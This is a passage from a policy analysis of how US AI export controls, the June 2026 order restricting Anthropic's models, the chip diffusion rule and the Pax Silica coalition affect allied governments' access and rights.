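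Even if Anthropic was right about the flaw, officials could not be sure on June 12. A government with a credible report about a dangerous model has a decent case for stopping access first and investigating afterwards, and warning dozens of foreign governments could have spread news of the flaw. Urgency explains the letter of June 26 much less well. By then officials had had two weeks to draw up a list of trustworthy users, and they could have started with the organisations abroad, reportedly including NATO, to which Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing on June 2, subject to security requirements. The list still contained only American organisations. Officials may have found it easier to vet domestic operators first, but allies would then still have waited longer for reasons unrelated to how much anyone trusted them.

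The procedure gave allies little opportunity to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, where an allied embassy would normally take a complaint, had no formal part in this decision.

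### What allies lost

The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so hardly any foreign hospital or ministry can have depended on it yet. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. Woodward and Rogoyski are right that allied users had neither warning nor a contractual remedy, and the same order would have done far more harm if it had applied to a two-year-old model with thousands of services built on it.

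The loss of Mythos was more serious for the institutions that had it or were about to get it. Axios writes that the withdrawal "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but gives no examples. Chatham House adds that restrictions on foreign access shut out AI safety institutes outside the United States, which weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. If the controls had lasted for months, American infrastructure operators would have been finding and fixing flaws with a tool their European counterparts lacked.

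Measured against the six allied rights, the position of allies in June was poor:

- They had no right to information. Anthropic itself learned of the order about 90 minutes before it had to comply, and there is no sign that any allied government knew sooner.
- Consultation, a vote and a veto had no place in the procedure.
- Assured access existed only as an arrangement with Anthropic, which the order overrode.
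- The one known legal challenge came from a customer suing in an American court. No body existed in which a state could claim a remedy.
- Exit was the strongest of the six, because substitutes for a three-day-old model were plentiful. That would not be true of a model with unique abilities, which is the kind most likely to attract an order.

Allied users benefited from a technical limitation. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so the order also took Fable away from Americans, which gave Anthropic and the government strong reasons to settle quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off foreigners alone. American customers would then have little reason to complain, and the government could keep the order in place for much longer. The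 June 26 letter had a somewhat similar effect for Mythos, as it restored access for American organisations while the rest had to wait.

### The allied response

The order took effect just before a meeting of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy describes the order's effects spreading worldwide as the governments gathered. According to Chatham House, the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced systems.

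Such a scheme would change only who gets an exemption, and the United States could still withdraw a model. That may be the most allies could hope for in a week of hurried diplomacy, and a place on the list would have been valuable in June. But Lutnick could edit the list at will, so a trusted partner could still have lost access. Chatham House also expects the scheme to deepen fears of a gap in capability and security between members and other countries. Middle powers with no American alliance would be the most likely to be left out.

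Commentators disagreed about how worried allies should be. The Washington think tank CEPA said it was justified to doubt whether the United States is a reliable partner and its companies reliable suppliers. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally.

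Christakis has the stronger argument about intent. Coercion would require Washington to have demanded something from an ally in return for restoring access, and there is no evidence that it did. The order also affected American customers and Anthropic's own researchers, and Lutnick lifted it after the company changed its safeguards.

*Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, AInauten's short digest of a TechCrunch article, lists the South Korean company SK Telecom's access to Mythos as one of the reported triggers, alongside the flaw that Amazon found. If true, officials objected partly to an allied company having the model at all, which would show distrust of an ally's security rather than an attempt to extract something from South Korea. But the digest gives no detail, and the explanations from Sacks and Kessler that Rozenshtein and S&P Global report do not mention SK Telecom's access.

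Some observers suspected instead that the order stemmed from a domestic quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that designation, and the two were still fighting over it in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this theory somewhat, since it suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. But it does not explain why only Anthropic received a formal order.

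This offers allies limited comfort. If the order had been an attempt to coerce allies, their governments could at least have bargained over it, but a government that loses access to a model because of a dispute between Washington and a Californian company has no concession to offer.

### Rules on model access since June

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was choosing which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

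Both statements could be true, because a developer can follow official wishes even if it does not need formal approval. Kessler was fairly open about the pressure behind the voluntary framework. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it when the outlet ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Unclear points included which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second point matters a great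 deal to an ally such as Britain, whose institute tests American models before release. A developer that had agreed to show a new model to the US government first might have to delay British access or deny it altogether, and British officials could not read the rule to find out.

The only formal rule on remote access since then concerns hardware. On November 19 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to chips and servers but not models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies to the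 chips inside the data centre, so the rule does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to an American model is receiving an export. But the department published this rule, including its countries and conditions, so a company in an allied country can read it and plan accordingly.

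## How chip export controls rank and bind allies

American controls on AI chips can limit how many advanced chips an ally buys, and can oblige its companies to follow American policy towards China when they sell chips, memory or chipmaking machines. The two effects often fall on different allies. The Netherlands has never faced a limit on buying AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML can no longer sell its best machines in China. Poland has no comparable company, but it spent four months in 2025 expecting a limit on its chip purchases.

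The controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A year later, BIS extended the licence requirement for chips to several more groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were. Neither rule rationed chips among close allies.

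### The diffusion rule's three tiers

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees. BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office.

Eighteen allies and partners made up the top tier: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass them to firms from outside the tier. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would refuse nearly every application. Every other country was in the middle tier and faced a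 cap on chips. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, makes the same complaint about Singapore.

The top tier included ten of the European Union's 27 members. The other seventeen included Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments guarded against diversion (the passing of chips to buyers who could not lawfully get them) and whose companies would use AI in the common interest. Harithas suspects that BIS also unofficially considered whether a country's export enforcement closely mirrored Washington's.

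Goods normally move freely inside the EU. Under the diffusion rule, a German company could have bought any number of Nvidia chips but would have needed American permission to resell any to a customer in Poland. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Under the rule, exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would also require a licence, and BIS would by default refuse one for most recipients outside the top tier. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. The rule did not restrict remote use, so foreigners could still send questions to American models. The June 2026 order later cut off this kind of access.

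### What the cap allowed

BIS set the middle tier's cap in units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Each middle-tier country could install 790,000,000 TPP in total from 2025 to 2027:

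790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Harithas gets 49,901, which differs because of rounding, and prices the allocation at roughly $1.25 billion. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds the number to 50,000.

In newer Nvidia chips, the same cap equals 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. The country would have the same amount of computation with fewer chips, because each newer chip does more work. Harithas presents the allowance as shrinking, which is true only relative to the leading developers, whose clusters would keep growing while the cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027.

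Most users in a capped country would probably not have noticed the cap. A customer could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) without a licence, and those chips would not have counted towards the cap. Nor would chips for companies that BIS had vetted and approved, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An approved American cloud company could therefore have built a large data centre near Warsaw and rented it to Polish hospitals. A Polish company could also have applied for approval, which would have allowed it to install about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.

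BIS intended even that higher limit to keep the country behind. It wrote that the limit represented clusters about 12 months, "or one generation", short of what the most advanced models would need. American cloud companies that wanted the broadest authorisation also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. Poland would have kept its access to AI but lost some agency, because its government would have needed Washington to relax the limit before it could build at the frontier.

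A government could double its country's cap on chip purchases by giving the United States security assurances. According to the White House, these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with American ones.

### From tiers to bilateral deals

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. This is the clearest success allied complaints have had, although Nvidia and the cloud companies also wanted the rule dropped and probably had more influence.

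The formal repeal took another eighteen months, and the delay left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes a possible gap through which Chinese AI companies may have bought Nvidia's newest chips for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad had applied all along, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

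Meanwhile the Trump administration had begun making deals with individual governments. The most important was with the United Arab Emirates, a close security partner that hosts American forces but has no NATO-style defence treaty with the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Press reports said the UAE would import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

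The UAE accepted several conditions:

- It would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.
- It would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.
- American cloud companies would run most of the capacity in Abu Dhabi.

G42 had already made one concession by starting to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

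The investment condition was new. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the diffusion rule never required buyers to put money into American AI infrastructure. Deals with this condition favour countries with capital over loyal allies. The UAE could afford the investment, but Portugal, a NATO member that the diffusion rule had left in the middle tier, could hardly have matched a campus of that size with an equal one in Texas.

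After the announcement, G42 had to wait until November 2025 for the Commerce Department to authorise its purchases, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, received the same allowance on the same day, after a parallel deal in which Saudi Arabia promised large investments in the United States. Had the diffusion rule survived, an approved Emirati company could have had about 26,000 GB300s by the end of 2025 and 84,400 by the end of 2027, by Harithas's conversion. So for G42's own purchases, the negotiated terms were not much more generous than those Washington had abandoned as too strict.

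### How American law reaches goods made abroad

Many of the goods that Washington controls never enter the United States. TSMC can make an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a supplier can build it into a server there and ship it to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule is the part of the export regulations that gives BIS authority over such a sale. For an AI chip it works as follows:

1. BIS looks at how the manufacturer made the chip. The chip meets this test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a factory made it with major equipment that is itself such a product. Advanced chips practically always do, because the industry depends on American design software and American machines.
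2. The chip must be powerful enough. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. Chips with a lower total also count if they pack enough performance into a small area.
3. The seller must know that the chip is going to a covered destination. Before 2025 these were particular groups of countries, but the diffusion rule changed the list to the whole world.
4. A chip that passes all three tests is subject to American export law as if it had left from California. The seller may still not need a licence. That depends on who the buyer is, where it is and what it will do with the chip.
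5. A later sale gets the same scrutiny. If the Malaysian owner resells the server to a company in Thailand, it has to check American law again.

A foreign company that ignores these rules risks fines and losing access to American technology. An advanced chip factory could not run for long without American parts and software.

The diffusion rule extended this reasoning to models. Suppose a French developer had trained a closed model in France, on Taiwanese-made chips, with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model's weights would have come under American jurisdiction because the chips were made with American technology and the data centre depended on them. The developer could have sent the weights to an Italian customer with suitable security without a licence. Although France was in the top tier, the developer would have needed a licence to send them to a Polish customer, and BIS would have refused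 it by default.

No French model had reached the threshold, so this never happened. In November 2026, BIS deleted the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of its chip controls. Morrison Foerster calls this combination a major development.

### What Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms gave up

With chipmaking equipment, the United States mostly tried to persuade allies to impose their own controls before applying American law to their companies. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the company's export licence in 2019. In early 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on a wider set of tools. The Dutch then required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use older deep ultraviolet technology. Japan did the same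 for 23 types of equipment, which affected companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon.

The losses are real but easy to exaggerate. China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, because Chinese factories bought as many permitted machines as they could. Larger losses may come later, since each restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to fund a domestic supplier.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those governments would keep deciding their own companies' licence applications, as long as their decisions stayed close to what Washington wanted. It is hard to say how freely they agreed to this arrangement. The Dutch government says its controls result from its own security assessment, and it has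 good reasons to worry about China's armed forces. But it made that assessment knowing what the United States could do if the Netherlands did not impose controls.

South Korea did not get an exemption, although it is a treaty ally and was in the diffusion rule's top tier as a buyer. The December 2024 controls also covered high-bandwidth memory, so American law now restricts what Samsung and SK Hynix, two of South Korea's biggest companies, can sell to China. Both companies also have large memory factories in China, and they used to have a standing authorisation to send American tools there. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a data centre contractor, reports that annual licences have replaced that authorisation, so the companies now need US government permission each year to keep equipping their own factories.

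The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would increase the pressure on all three countries. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including immersion machines and the servicing of tools already in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own law to their companies. These machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, so under a ban on servicing, equipment that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold lawfully years ago would gradually degrade, and the companies would have to break promises to customers.

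American firms such as Applied Materials already face tighter rules than their foreign competitors, and they complain, fairly, that China buys elsewhere. A common standard would fix that. To create one, the bill would make allies choose between adopting American policy and having it imposed on them, so they would be consulted but have little influence over the outcome.

### The November 2026 rule and the defence bill

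Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could often rent them in another country. The November 19 rule on data centres closed much of that route. A seller now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equivalent to about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across them.

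The rule applies worldwide. It covers a Japanese operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese games company, even if the chips arrived in Osaka before the rule existed. According to Morrison Foerster, operators with existing arrangements like this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm also says that some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deals are contestable. An allied company could therefore find that it had broken a law it reasonably believed it was following.

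BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore is a close security partner. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt, although sellers must report those transactions. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore add these chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor must wait for one. American owners are arguably easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over local companies.

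The outcome is good for Poland and the Baltic states, because the repeal removed the diffusion rule's caps and none of these countries is on the new list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". An embassy that had spent years building contacts in the bureau may have been raising its concerns with an office that did not write the rule. Companies and governments can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

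Congress may add more controls. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the full House's version of the annual defence bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. In early December lawmakers were still weighing stricter chip controls for the final text and seeking President Trump's approval, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Controls written into a statute would be harder for a president to relax, whether in a trade negotiation with China or as a favour to an ally.

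### The case for tight controls and the allied complaints

Supporters of tight controls first cite the risk of diversion. BIS justified the diffusion rule partly by citing reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips suggests that the problem is large. The bureau also held that some risk remains "even when the end user is a validated entity" in an ally with strong export controls. It is probably right, since one careless distributor is enough for chips to be diverted.

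Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, as their own executives say. If the United States and its allies closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped rivals from copying American models, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The paper cites an estimate that America would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Allies would benefit too, because they are also targets of Chinese hacking and would otherwise face a Chinese military with better AI.

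Anthropic competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict, so its forecast deserves some caution. The lead so far is also much smaller than the one it forecast. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Supporters of the controls can answer that the lead is small because the controls leaked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides some evidence for this, citing unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely.

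Allies object less to the aim of the controls than to how Washington divides the burden. In January 2026, BIS (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents under the new limits. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so this is about 18 times the cap that the diffusion rule had set for Poland. The comparison is a little unfair because 900,000 is a ceiling on what BIS might approve, while Poland's cap did not apply to approved companies and never took effect. Still, it is hard for Washington to ask ASML to stop servicing old machines in China for security reasons while allowing Nvidia to sell modern chips there.

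Harithas warns of a slower harm from the diffusion rule. Middle-tier countries had accepted American controls when China was the target, and the rule showed them that the same controls could be used against them. He expected some to build a modest technology base of their own or to adopt open models, many of them Chinese. One can support tight controls on China without rationing chips to allies. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues that America should export its compute, but not to China.

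The evidence on diversion supports checking who owns and uses the chips, wherever they are. It gives much weaker support to a flat national cap, which would have treated a Polish university and a shell company alike. The main part of the November rule is better designed on this point because it is based on the customer, but the rule's five-country list again ranks by nationality.

### The rights each regime gave

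None of these regimes gave allies a vote, a veto or recourse to an outside body that could order a remedy, but they differed in what else allies could rely on.

| Regime | What an ally could count on | What it could not count on |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Four months' notice, a chance to comment before complying, and published limits to the end of 2027 | The limits themselves, which BIS abandoned before they took effect |
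| Gulf deals | Direct negotiation over the terms | Delivery, which still depended on American licences |
| Equipment controls | For Japan and the Netherlands, licensing by their own officials | A lasting exemption, or for South Korean factories in China, tools beyond the current year |
| November 2026 rule | Published terms and 90 days to seek a licence for existing arrangements | A hearing before the rule took effect |

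On paper, the diffusion rule gave middle-tier countries more than the deals that replaced it. Under the rule, Portugal could see how many chips it would get and plan for three years, but its supply was capped. Under the deals, the United Arab Emirates could negotiate for more chips but had to wait six months for the first authorisation to a national company. Neither country had assured access, because the United States had made no binding commitment.

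Japan and the Netherlands came closest to sharing in decisions. Their own officials handle the cases, hear from the companies and can refuse or delay in marginal ones. But this role depends on an exemption in American regulations. BIS can withdraw the exemption, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline on it.

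## Membership on conditions: Pax Silica and American AI exports

The United States imposes export controls by itself, but it has also asked other governments to join a coalition. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. A country joins by signing a short declaration. Members can attend meetings, may take part in joint projects and get some help buying American AI. In return they give mostly political support, although American officials have been looking for ways to ask for more.

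### The members and the agenda

Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. On March 17, Sweden became the first EU member to sign, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI race against China gets a boost* (2026).

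Pax Silica's membership does not match American alliances. India and Kazakhstan have joined without a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan has one with Russia. Canada, a founding member of NATO, had still not joined after the second summit in June. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists this inconsistency among the common criticisms, along with complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

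Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs Pax Silica. At a January 2026 event transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the moderator asked what the members had signed up for. Helberg mostly described subjects they would discuss. One was what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that Washington would not "wake up tomorrow" to find that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Another was how to respond when a country floods the market with cheap goods to ruin its competitors. Some members were already talking about preferential access to one another's minerals.

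The State Department hosts the summits and announces new members, and it planned the working groups from the start. Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that Pax Silica is "a two-way street" whose members can help shape its priorities (*AI security*, 2026). A persuasive member may well help shape them, but the declaration provides no procedure for doing so.

### The declaration and the six allied rights

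The full text of the Pax Silica Declaration accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Lithuanian government's later copy, *Pax Silica Declaration*, has the same wording. The text often uses the verbs "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage" for what the signatories do. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy and works mainly as a signal.

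The declaration can still be compared with the six allied rights:

| Right | Nearest wording in the declaration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Cooperation in enforcing each country's rules on sensitive technology | A duty to warn partners of a new restriction |
| Consultation | "coordination is essential" against dumping and overcapacity | A duty to hear objections before restricting models or chips |
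| Assured access | "we will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | Named products, quantities, a period, and a definition of "trusted partners" |
| A vote or veto | None | A body that takes decisions |
| A remedy for breach | None | A binding obligation, and someone to judge whether a state has broken it |
| A workable exit | "reducing excessive dependencies" | Any help with finding or paying for a substitute |

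The sentence on access is the only one in which the signatories state what they "will" do, and it covers "the full stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. But they promise only to endeavour to provide that access, so a government that tried to supply a partner and then decided its own security came first would have kept its word. The sentence applies to every signatory, so Japan has made the same limited promise about photoresist as the United States has about AI models.

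A member can leave easily because nothing binds it to stay, but it would then have to replace whatever it has come to rely on. The phrase about excessive dependencies names no country, so a European government could at least cite it to justify buying fewer American cloud services.

### The June summit

The second summit took place in Washington on June 25, 2026. Ten countries joined Pax Silica that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU, expecting better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The EU gave up little by signing, since the declaration does not call for changes to the AI Act or any other EU law.

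Thirty-five countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which was open to non-members of Pax Silica. MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The statement is also symbolic, but it concerns signatories' domestic AI policy, and American developers would be among the main beneficiaries if those countries kept their rules light.

The summit came at an awkward time, when Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for 13 days because of the Commerce Department's order. The day after the summit, the department restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only. By then, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea as members, but their having signed made no visible difference. Two weeks during an emergency may be an unfair test of a young coalition, but this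 was the first time that an American restriction on a model had tested the promise of access.

The same week, Helberg attacked digital sovereignty, the push for home-grown AI infrastructure, as "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity". He evidently does not count dependence on American AI among the dependencies to be reduced under the declaration. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) sets his remarks beside a forecast from Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, who expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, as calls for sovereignty grow.

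### Money, land and the inner group

In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a small American outlet, could not establish how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The full sum equals about three hours of the capital spending that the five big American technology companies plan for 2026. The department hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add much more.

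Panama may receive up to $50 million for a system that checks cargo with AI. The system would combine shipping records and customs declarations, estimate which shipments are risky and speed trusted ones through. Companies had eight days in August to apply for the work. Bureaucracy Times found no confirmed recipient by mid-November, and says it is unclear who could see the data and how a wrongly excluded shipper would get the error corrected. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law.

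The Philippines, a treaty ally, is contributing land for a planned 16.2 km² economic security zone at New Clark City, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes as the initiative's first infrastructure project. The zone would draw on the country's minerals, electronics industry and position near Taiwan and Japan. Many Filipinos oppose it, and Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports large demonstrations against it in November. The zone could bring jobs and factories that Manila would struggle to attract alone, but contributing land is a much firmer commitment than any the United States has made in the declaration.

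Ten members went further on November 15 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Washington Examiner had named the same ten as core members in March. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

The new text defines two groups of assets to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) adds that the signatories want stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both. For a country like Japan, that could mean policing its exporters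 more strictly.

The ten also proposed working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. How these will operate is still undecided. If they become active, they are the most likely place for an ally to gain something like a right to be consulted. For example, Britain could ask the security group for advance notice of restrictions on models. Germany is not one of the ten, so it would have to ask Britain to raise the matter, and may later find that the ten have already decided what counts as sensitive.

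### China's rival organisation and the August letter

In July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. He promoted China's open-weight models as an alternative to American influence, an attractive offer to a government that has just seen Washington switch off a model. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, so the offer may not last.

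Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June as its first Central Asian member, bringing large reserves of critical minerals. It then also signed the agreement establishing the Chinese organisation, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). In August it was the only country known to belong to both. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

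The State Department drafted a letter in response, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters reported on August 14 that it had seen the letter, which is undated. In it, the department writes that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter does not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Countries that joined the Chinese organisation would lose their place in the American coalition.

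Reuters could not determine when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first, and the department refused to comment. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO* describes Astana as reportedly under pressure to choose between the two. Radio Azattyk is the Kazakh service of RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Kazakhstan seems to have kept both memberships. On November 9 the Astana Times published an opinion piece by Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, whose title refers to the two partnerships as current policy.

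The argument for exclusivity is reasonable, but it only fits the working groups. If members are going to discuss which technologies to keep from China and where their supply chains are weak, they need to trust that nobody will pass the information on. The official made a similar point to Reuters, asking how a country could be a trusted partner in one system while joining a body that China designed to advance another. But many of the 35 had agreed to nothing more than a "shared vision", and under the draft they would be asked to limit their relations with China without being offered any firmer access to American AI.

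The China analyst Rui Ma objected that alliances are not permanent and that the letter might do Washington more harm than good. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) quotes Ma contrasting a side that weaponises supply chains with one that promotes open technology. That contrast is generous to Beijing, which used its near-monopoly over critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, condemns Pax Silica as an exclusive "small circle" and does not mention China's mineral controls.

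The threat would have little effect on most treaty allies at first, since none of them is known to have joined the Chinese organisation. It would matter more as a precedent, because Pax Silica began without conditions on members' other partnerships, and if Washington can add one by letter, it can add others.

### Complete packages for export

The American AI Exports Program handles sales, which are not part of Pax Silica. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department runs it. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular foreign markets, combining chips and other data centre hardware, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care. If the government selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic support and public finance, including loans and guarantees, but they still have to comply with American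 export controls.

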